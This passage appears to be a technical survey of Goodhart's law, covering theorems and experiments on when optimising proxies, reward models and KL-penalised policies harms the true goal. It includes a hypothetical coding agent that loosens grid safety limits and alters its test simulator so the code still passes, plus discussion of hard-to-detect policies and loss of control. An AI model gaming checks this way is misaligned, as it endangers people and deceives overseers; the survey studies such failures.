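Neth's society of happiness and beauty, whose planner maximises happiness alone, is simple enough to follow step by step. If x is happiness and y is beauty, neither of which can be negative, the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20, so each extra unit of happiness costs twice as much as the one before. If the planner spends the spare resources before cutting anything, a society that starts at (3, 3) goes through these stages:

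| Stage | Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | Total (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.59 | 3 | 6.59 |
| Total is back where it began | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The society is at least as well off as it was at the start for the first 80% of the rise in happiness, and becomes worse off only in the last fifth. When the spare resources run out, a small gain in happiness reduces beauty by one and a half times as much, and by the end it reduces beauty by 19 times as much. The budget limits how far the planner can go. The step formula alone would have set no limit, because the goal is a plain sum with no curvature.

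If a society starts at (2, 2), its total rises from 4 to 6, when happiness reaches 4, and then falls, but still ends slightly above its initial level.

An incomplete proxy can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the goal is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Maximising y drives x to zero, as the theorem predicts, but this also maximises the goal, because each unit of the budget contributes twice as much when spent on y.

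### When the end is worse than the start

The first theorem therefore doesn't show that maximising a proxy is bad. That needs a further assumption about how much the omitted features matter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called compactness, which roughly holds when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible with the available resources or bad. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements tend to produce it. Given compactness, they prove that fully maximising the proxy brings utility below any chosen level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Among the feasible worlds at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. If the robot reduces an omitted attribute in that world and uses the freed resources to improve the proxy, the score rises. The new world must then lie below the chosen level,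 because the old one had the highest score of any feasible world at or above it.

One of Neth's two objections is to the proviso about how far attributes can fall. Happiness and beauty satisfy compactness, yet the society at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to minus a million, the planner could ruin the society. So compactness alone doesn't show that anyone will be worse off. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer read the theorem similarly, as roughly a proof that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

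The other objection is that compactness rules out any goal with a worst possible value. Suppose we map the total of happiness and beauty onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how worlds rank. The planner would make the same mistakes, but compactness would fail because no world could score below zero. Whether a policy leaves people worse off should not depend on how we number the outcomes.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that depend only on how worlds compare. Minimal Balance holds if every best attainable world contains more than the minimum of some omitted feature. Maximising the proxy then cannot reach a best attainable world. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves us worse off than we are now. Both societies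 in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, because the best total without beauty is 4.25, which is below that society's current total of 6 but above the other's 4.

Given the first theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. It is valuable mainly because it replaces a question about the shape of a utility function with one that people can sometimes answer. They are asked whether they would give up an unmeasured thing completely to get as much as possible of what they measure. Nobody would give up all sleep for any number of steps, so a step count fails this test. The question is much harder to answer for a proxy that covers most of what a society values, because the things it omits may be ones nobody has thought of.

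Neth points out that a proxy can include every feature and still go wrong by weighting them incorrectly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy gives a large reward for an end and a small one for a means to that end. An agent that goes for the end collects the large reward but then has to spend a very long time in a common state that yields little. If it stays at the means, it collects the small reward at every step, which comes to more on average. An agent that fully maximises the proxy therefore stays there and never pursues the end.

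### Systems that have used up their easy gains

John Wentworth's 2019 post *Constructing Goodhart* explains another reason why starting points matter. The post is about how to build a simple model in which optimising a proxy is worse than not optimising at all. This is harder than it sounds, because when the proxy is the true goal plus noise of roughly constant size, more optimisation usually still helps, as it did with the bell curve.

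Wentworth uses the old story of the Soviet nail factory, which had a target for the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number of nails is a safe proxy if the manager uses it only to decide how many machines to buy, because the machines affect value only through the number of nails. It can fail if the manager also uses it to choose the shape of the mould, which affects both number and size. The proxy is therefore safe for any decision, even a big one, whose effects on the goal all pass through it.

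Even with moulds, maximising the number of nails would probably be safe at first in a randomly designed factory. Its mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it makes giant useless nails, a smaller mould improves both their number and their size. Real factories are different because people have already worked on them. People easily agree on changes that improve one measure without harming another, so Wentworth expects most real systems to be near the Pareto frontier, where improving any one measure has to make something else worse.

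This need not mean harm overall. A factory of perfectionists may be making far too few nails, and a target for the number of nails would help it for a while. The same is true on the edge of Neth's budget, where there are no spare resources. A society there with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty can raise its total from 6 to 6.64 by pursuing happiness until it has about 3.32 of each. A society already at that point loses from the first step, so happiness is not even a locally valid proxy there, and small steps offer no protection. As Neth notes, Actual Balance allows for this. It guarantees a bad end but not any improvement along the way.

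A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* adds that a proxy needs some room below the frontier to look good at all. While there are spare resources, more happiness means a higher total, and the planner learns to trust the measure. Trade-offs begin when the spare resources run out, so the planner's trust is based on conditions that no longer apply.

Real systems are probably less well run than Wentworth expects. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that deaths in a Vienna maternity ward fell sharply when doctors washed their hands in chlorinated lime, which cost almost nothing, and for years most of the profession ignored him. A measure of deaths would have helped the profession a great deal. Still, a proxy is more likely to go wrong from the start in a well-run institution than in a badly run one.

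### Replacing the proxy along the way

If each proxy works only near its starting point, the designers could keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this succeeds. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources when slightly more is spent on it. If the designers fill the proxy with the most sensitive attributes and score them by the true goal with everything else held fixed, then any rise in the proxy is also a rise in the goal within some neighbourhood of the present state. The proof resembles the one for the step condition. The benefit of moving resources to more sensitive attributes is proportional to the distance moved and the possible error to its square, so the benefit exceeds the error when the move is short enough.

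The guarantee applies only to an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when the resources this frees are used to increase the proxy. A robot without this restriction might destroy any amount of beauty for a tiny increase in happiness. The designers' best option against the worst such robot is to switch it off immediately.

If the robot is efficient, the designers can make these short moves one after another. In the happiness and beauty example, at (4, 2), a unit of resources does four times as much good when spent on beauty as on happiness. The designers would make beauty the proxy, let the robot work until the two sensitivities were equal, at about 3.32 of each, and then stop it. They must review the proxy before the robot leaves the neighbourhood where that proxy works, so a robot that changes the world ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often.

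Another remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant while the robot works, so that the proxy and the goal rise together however hard the robot optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. The process then converges on the best attainable state if the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the other attributes stay fixed, and the goal and cost functions are suitably regular.

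Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. To switch from happiness to beauty, the designers have to know how much beauty there is and what a little more would be worth, but they left beauty out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it. Holding every omitted attribute constant is just as demanding, since the designers may have to protect things no one has identified.

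This is a serious objection to the full theorem, but less so to the basic idea. Choosing which attributes go into the next proxy requires only a ranking of their sensitivities, and people often have a fair idea of the ranking even when they have no scale for measuring them. A doctor can tell a patient who walks 15,000 steps a day and sleeps four hours that sleep now matters more than steps, without putting a number on either. Neth's own procedure of stopping when things seem to be getting worse requires even less information, but it loses the guarantee of a good result.

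### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to a very capable agent before maximisation was safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A natural measure from information theory is the number of bits the objective carries about the true goal.

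Their definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result of behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or the goal. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the expected result when a highly capable agent maximises an objective that carries no information about what people want. Such a robot might rearrange the world to suit a random scoring function, which would be far worse than falling over. A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold that lies between the two baselines. Depending on where the threshold is set, the word can cover mild disappointments as well as disasters.

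For example, a superintelligent coding agent might manage the software of an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes make a huge blackout much more likely. The designers could rule out this trick after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many others to list in advance.

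Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information in any objective that keeps performance above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(T, B)

Here a is the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the chance that an agent aiming for exactly that outcome could get it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. T is the threshold. B is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability B.

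The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In a simplified version of the proof, the outcomes fall into many groups, only one group is attainable, and the agent picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The objective therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. If a is one in a million, there are a million groups, and the total information required is the sum of what is required for each.

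The bound can be small. If a is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline B is 0.01, then D is 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, smaller than most phone photographs. A labeller who says which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. An objective that met this minimum could still be unsafe.

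Marklund and colleagues reach a much gloomier conclusion because they consider far larger numbers. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Lowering the baseline B from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound only from 2.3 million to about 9 million bits, because D grows with the logarithm of 1/B. For D to reach one terabyte at the same threshold, B would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being almost inconceivably rare among those that an uninformed objective would select. They may be that rare if an outcome is a complete physical description of the world, since very few of the possible arrangements of a city's atoms would form a city.

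But with outcomes this detailed, it also becomes hard to accept the theorem's assumption that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning how good one outcome is tells us nothing about any other, whereas human values for different outcomes are related. Someone who approves of a future in which the grid runs well will also approve of the same future with one log entry a second later. A short rule such as "leave the safety limits alone" settles an enormous number of cases.

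A second version of the theorem partly deals with this. It sorts outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. Here *a* is the attainability of a whole cell rather than of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If one outcome in a cell is out of reach, the others tend to be too, so the cell is little easier to reach than a single outcome.

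That seems right for narrow cells and wrong for broad ones. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. A cell such as "the grid keeps running and nobody tampers with the limits" might be even easier to reach. The difficulty would then be describing the cell precisely enough that a capable agent could not find an outcome that met the description but was not what we meant. The theorem does not measure this difficulty, because it takes the cells as known. It gives a good reason why a fixed objective might need a great deal of information, but it does not estimate how much human values require.

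### Some pressure is better than none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent in this result maximises λ times its expected proxy score minus the KL divergence from a default policy, where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows the default, and as λ grows it approaches full maximisation of the proxy. The default is random behaviour with the contemporary value. If some of the default behaviours are really better than others, for any budget of information, even a thousandth of a bit, there is a proxy within that budget and some positive pressure at which the agent does better than the default.

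The result shows only that such a proxy exists. The proof uses a scaled-down copy of the true goal plus independent random noise, which is unusually well behaved for a bad proxy. For other proxies, the initial optimisation pressure helps only if the proxy and the goal have a positive covariance across the default behaviour. This covariance plays the same role as the positive inner product in the step condition, and optimising a proxy without it does harm from the start. The theorem doesn't give the right amount of pressure or the size of the gain.

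The range of optimisation pressure that helps can be narrow. Suppose the grid's software does nothing half the time, makes a sound repair 49.9% of the time and loosens a safety limit 0.1% of the time. Doing nothing has a proxy score and a true value of 0, and a repair has 1 for both. Loosening a limit has a proxy score of 3 but a true value of −10. The average true value is 0.49 by default. It rises to 0.62 at λ = 1, because the software makes more repairs, then falls to −0.08 at λ = 2 and −3.8 at λ = 3. The average proxy score rises throughout. The divergence from the default is only 0.13 nats at λ = 1 and 0.61 nats at λ = 2.

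## Theorems about rare, large errors in the proxy

The proxy in the last example scored idleness and sound repairs correctly and was wrong only about actions that loosened safety limits, which were one in a thousand. Another family of theorems covers errors of this kind. In these theorems, the proxy U equals the true goal V plus an error X, rather than V with some features omitted, and the results depend largely on how common very large values of X are.

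A proxy's errors can mislead only if they differ between options, whatever their average size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overrates every option by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so hard selection does no harm.

### One faulty score in a thousand

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. By symmetry, an option that scores u has an expected goal value of u/2. This is the bell-curve case again, in which searching harder always helps.

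Now suppose the proxy is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000, and its error on each remaining option is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. Best-of-n picks the truly best option in a sample unless the sample contains an option with an error, which then almost always wins. These faulty options have an average goal value of zero, the same as options picked at random. The chance that a sample has no faulty options is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 draws and 37% for 1,000. The best of 1,000 sound options has an expected goal value of 3.24, so the expected value for 1,000 draws is about 0.37 × 3.24, or 1.2. The last column of the table differs only in making every faulty option worth −10.

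| Draws | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, rare error | Expected goal, rare error on options worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0 | −10 |

At 10 and 100 draws, the proxy with rare errors does better than the noisy one when faulty options are merely average. A tester who checked the rare-error proxy's scores against the truth for 100 random options would find no errors nine times in ten.

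When the faulty options are average, hard search eventually picks a winner no better than a random pick. When they are worth −10, the expected goal value peaks at about 1.7 near 30 draws and is far below zero by 1,000, so hard search is harmful.

The harm requires a link between the error and the goal. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, show that if the two are independent, selecting high scores never gives a lower average goal value than choosing at random. For any fixed error x, an option reaches a threshold t only if its goal value is at least t − x, and discarding options with lower goal values can't lower the average. This is true for every x, so it is true overall. The proof doesn't apply to the last column of the table, where the errors fall only on terrible options.

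### Heavy and light tails

A distribution has a light tail if very large values become rare at least exponentially fast, and a heavy tail if they stay more common than that. To see why this matters, compare an option whose goal is 1 with an option whose goal is 0. To score at least t, the better one needs an error of t − 1 and the worse one needs an error of t. How much more likely the better option is to reach the threshold depends on the error's tail:

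| Error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 7 times | about 15,000 times |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x^2.5 | 5.7 times | 1.3 times |

Raising the threshold increases the advantage of good options if the error is normal, leaves it unchanged if the error is exponential, and gradually eliminates it if the error follows a power law. Under a power law, an error of at least ten is nearly as likely as an error of at least nine, so a worse option that needs the larger error to pass the threshold is nearly as likely to pass as a better one.

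In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate how the expected value of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes as optimisation of its proxy increases. If the proxy's error is exponentially distributed, the expected value rises and then stays level. They call this a weak Goodhart effect because further optimisation is useless. If the error follows a power law, the expected value rises, drops sharply and returns to 0.5, its value with no optimisation. They call this a strong effect because more optimisation does harm during the drop.

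Thomas and Kwa prove a more general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and the goal's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor, the goal's expected value returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit.

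Heavy tails can also help, if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's. When both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates the highest scores. If a few start-ups are worth billions and an investor's valuations are seldom wrong by more than a few million, the firm with the highest valuation will almost certainly be one of those few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in such cases the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 among the top scorers.

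These theorems describe a limit that a real search may never approach, so a proxy can meet the condition for success and still be nearly worthless for every feasible search. The error in the rare-error proxy cannot exceed 1,000, so it counts as light-tailed, and the theorem implies that the proxy will eventually recover. A million draws contain about a thousand faulty options, several of them close to the maximum error, and the goal then affects which one is selected. But the expected goal is still only about 0.6 at a million draws, and reaching 3 takes about a billion.

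The correlation between the proxy and the goal is not much help in predicting when further selection becomes counterproductive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for a power-law error and a bounded goal, this happens once the selected fraction falls below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation before optimisation. By this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting no more narrowly than about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, selection becomes counterproductive at a fraction of about one in four million, rather than the one in 256 that the rule would give.

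### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often try to keep an AI system close to its base policy by subtracting the KL divergence from its reward. The agent in Goldilocks' Law works this way, with λ as the weight on the proxy. Its best policy multiplies each output's base probability by a number proportional to e^(λU), where the proxy U is the sum of the goal V and the error X. This number factors into e^(λV) × e^(λX). If the error is independent of the goal and the average of e^(λX) is finite, that average is the same for good outputs as for bad ones, so the expected goal is exactly what it would be with a perfect proxy.

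With a heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite for every positive λ. Even under a very strict penalty, no policy is best, because another always scores higher. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy can reach any target average score while keeping its divergence from the base policy below any positive limit, however small.

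Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new policy produces such errors once in 10,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by more than 100, but its divergence from the base policy is only about 0.003 nats. If errors exceeded x with probability e^(−x) instead, the divergence would be about 100 nats. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare an output was under the base policy, and under a heavy tail that logarithm grows much more slowly than the score.

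Kwa and colleagues also show that when the true goal has a light tail, a policy that barely diverges from the base policy has almost the same expected value on that goal. They call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy score is enormous but the goal is no higher than if nobody had optimised. This outcome is less dramatic than the name suggests, at least if the base policy is harmless.

The new policy behaves normally 9,999 times in 10,000, so it would be hard to distinguish from the base policy by watching it. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post about the same result, objected that the extreme outputs would have to occur during training, where their huge scores would make them easy to spot. According to the reply, this is true of current methods, but future training might work partly inside the model, where people could not inspect the rewards.

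The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training, which might allow the goal to rise. Developers can cap the reward, but the cap may introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards might be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

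Best-of-n is less exposed to these errors, because it cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before. An output that occurred once in 10¹⁸ tries will occur at most once in 10¹⁴ under best-of-10,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this sort to prove that the average score under best-of-n grows only slowly with n, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. It also proves a similar bound for a penalty that is stricter than KL on large changes in probability. These results limit the growth of the proxy score, but they do not prevent losses on the goal, which best-of-10,000 reduced to zero in the first example with rare errors.

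### Errors that depend on the goal

Assuming that the error is independent of an option's true value makes the mathematics easier, but real errors often come from whatever is wrong with the option. When a company invents profits, the fraud makes it look better than it is and also makes it worth less.

Having unbiased errors doesn't help much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but are heavier-tailed for worse options. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the selected options get worse, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

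They also simulate a recommender system. Its users have fixed tastes, but their requests drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy understates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the one the proxy ranked first scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this as strong evidence about real systems, and the scoring formula makes a near-perfect match worth vastly more than a good one. Even so, the large error came from one wrong number in a model of the user, not from random noise.

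Reducing the error can even make the outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal goal and a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If the error is independent of the goal, the expected goal at a given score is a fifth of that score, so it grows without limit as the score rises. If the error is then removed from every option whose goal is above 1 or below −1, the highest scores come almost entirely from options with goals between −1 and 1, and the expected goal no longer grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues say it approaches 0, although a direct calculation gives a limit of 1.

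Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, try to drop the independence assumption. They classify cases by what happens to the goal as selection gets harder. The effect is benign if the goal still reaches its maximum while its correlation with the proxy fades to zero, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. A goal that rises and then returns to its ordinary average counts as a weak case under these definitions, although it was a strong case under the 2024 ones.

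Their first result covers a goal and an error that follow a joint normal distribution. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. Among options that score above a high threshold u, the expected goal is approximately

u × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the error, this is always positive, so harder selection improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi's conclusion that dependence does not change the outcome when both tails are light is too broad, even for normal distributions. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −u/4, so harder selection makes the goal steadily worse. But this proxy is negatively correlated with the goal, so it would do harm in small steps too. A joint normal distribution never produces a proxy that helps at first and harms later, because the expected goal changes linearly with the proxy.

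Other light-tailed distributions do produce one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They suppose that a reward model's scores follow one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first becomes more accurate and then less, and its accuracy eventually falls to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

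n = exp(d² / 2s²)

where d is the gap between the two averages and s is the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. Halving s moves it to about 3,000. So a small change in how widely wrong answers vary can decide whether the problem appears in almost every search or in almost none. When Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to sets of 10,000 answers to mathematics and programming problems, right answers had higher average scores and wrong answers often had the larger variance.

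Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which options with a lower goal tend to have larger errors. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, so this is a strong case by their definition. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the expected goal by a hundred for one tail, and by a thousand for a lighter one. This happens because a very large error is evidence that the goal is low, and the evidence is stronger when such errors are rarer. Whether heavier tails are worse therefore depends on how the error and the goal are related.

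### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that a chat model had written. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. One plot had an outlier that could mean a heavy tail, but a standard estimate of tail thickness was consistent with a light one.

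Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the paper also used a program that changed tokens one at a time to find texts that Starling scored highly. The best text it found scored only a few points above the chat model's average and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains from very little divergence.

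The evidence suggests light tails, but only within the range tested. A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about outputs that occur once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Choosing the best of 16,000 draws corresponds to a divergence of about 9 nats, whereas the policy that wrote the fridge summary had a divergence of 250. The chat model's texts also started from five random tokens instead of real requests, and tail shape can vary with the request. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates tail shape separately for each prompt, although it uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean a bounded score with many responses close to the maximum.

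Kwa and colleagues also measured the reward, not the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, but the goal and the error could in principle both have heavy tails that cancel out in the reward. Even a light-tailed error guarantees success only if it is independent of the goal. Over-optimisation of reward models does occur in practice, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence, because the features that make a reward model overrate a text may also make the text bad. If so, the tail measurements are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart but not against this kind of over-optimisation.

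Tail thickness also depends partly on the scale of the scores. Zhang and colleagues accept that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they tested heavy tails by raising the scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their signs. This leaves every ranking unchanged, so best-of-n would pick the same text from the same sample whether it used the original scores or their cubes. But cubing gives normally distributed scores a heavy tail, which is enough to undermine a KL penalty. The thickness of a reward's tail therefore matters only for methods that use the size of a score rather than just its rank.

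### From reward models to general-purpose AI

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI. It argues that some gap between a model's objective and the true goal is inevitable, because limited data, computing power and model size prevent training from fully achieving its objective, and because that objective never fully captures what developers want. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of this gap or know in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity, and that they are liable to lose control of their systems if they don't.

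There is surely a gap between the proxy and the true goal, but that proves little, since a gap also exists in the normal case, where more selection always helps. The conclusion also assumes, among other things, that the unknown tail is probably unfavourable, because the gap can grow in the many directions that the objective leaves open. But many sources of error could also make the tail light, since the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Heavy tails arise more naturally when an error compounds, as it might in a recommender that changes its users' tastes and then learns from the result. The assumption of an unfavourable tail is therefore plausible for systems that reshape their own surroundings and weaker for others.

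Maier and colleagues also treat training as generating many models at random and keeping only those with the highest scores. Gradient descent instead adjusts one model step by step, and the outcome depends on where it starts and what is easy to learn. It may never reach the extreme models that determine the theorem's result, or it may reach them sooner than random selection would. So we cannot convert a result about the top one in a million models into an amount of training.

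Maier and colleagues get from a bad score on the true goal to a loss of control by adding instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any aim gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The tail theorems don't support this idea, because they concern only the average value of the goal. A model in the strong regime could write terrible summaries and do nothing worse. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable, but their own argument is conditional on it.

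Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the turning point beforehand is better supported. But where people can check outcomes, they can look for the decline directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares the proxy's ranking with the true value of candidates near the top, and separates the question of whether the tail is bad from the question of how many draws it takes to do harm. This requires known outcomes, which developers would not have for a failure they could not recover from. Maier and colleagues care most about such failures, but their proposed limit would also be hardest to set for them, because developers who don't know where the decline begins don't know how early to stop.

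## Experiments that compare a proxy with a reference goal

Researchers can check for the decline directly in experiments where they choose the true goal themselves. They usually treat the scores of a large reward model, called the gold reward, as the truth. They use these scores to label the preferred text in each of many pairs, then train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and record its proxy and gold scores as it moves away from its starting point.

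Tracing a smooth curve takes far more ratings than most teams could buy from people, but a gold model can generate as many as they need. Because the same model also provides both the training labels and the final scores, the proxy can go wrong only through its own limits, such as too few parameters, too little data or outputs unlike those it learned from.

### The first fitted curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the best-known early experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and the team kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. Most of the policies they optimised were language models with 1.2 billion parameters.

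With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold reward is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. Roughly speaking, α measures the benefit of moving in the direction the proxy favours, and β measures a loss that grows with distance.

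For best-of-n, the gain αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at twice that distance, and any farther the policy is worse than when it started. Since d is the square root of the divergence, twice the distance means four times the divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 6.25 nats and vanish at 25. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to reach 25 nats, so with such a proxy it could lose some of its gains but would never in practice end up below its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning can go that far if training continues.

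Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 draws, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The other curve has an infinite slope at the start, and they say that it probably doesn't hold near there. The measured gold reward rose at first, so small steps helped with these proxies, but the formula can't be used to estimate how much the smallest steps help.

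Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came later. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. As in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but here it also reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues relate the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart failure. Regressional error explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but with normal, independent noise it would not make the gold reward fall. They therefore expect β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's outputs move outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They suggest answer length as an example. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops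 helping.

This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Yano and colleagues often found a wider spread of scores among wrong answers, which could produce the same rise and fall without any unfamiliar text. Retraining the proxy on the policy's new outputs is one way to distinguish the two explanations, since it should help a great deal if unfamiliarity is the problem.

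The averages also hide a lot of variation. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the number of draws increased:

| Draws | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
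| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer ranked first among 10 draws, but an answer about a tornado ranked first among 100, which is a small example of over-optimisation. The gold score then recovered, so nobody could have located the average peak from this one question.

### Sudden drops as agents grow more capable

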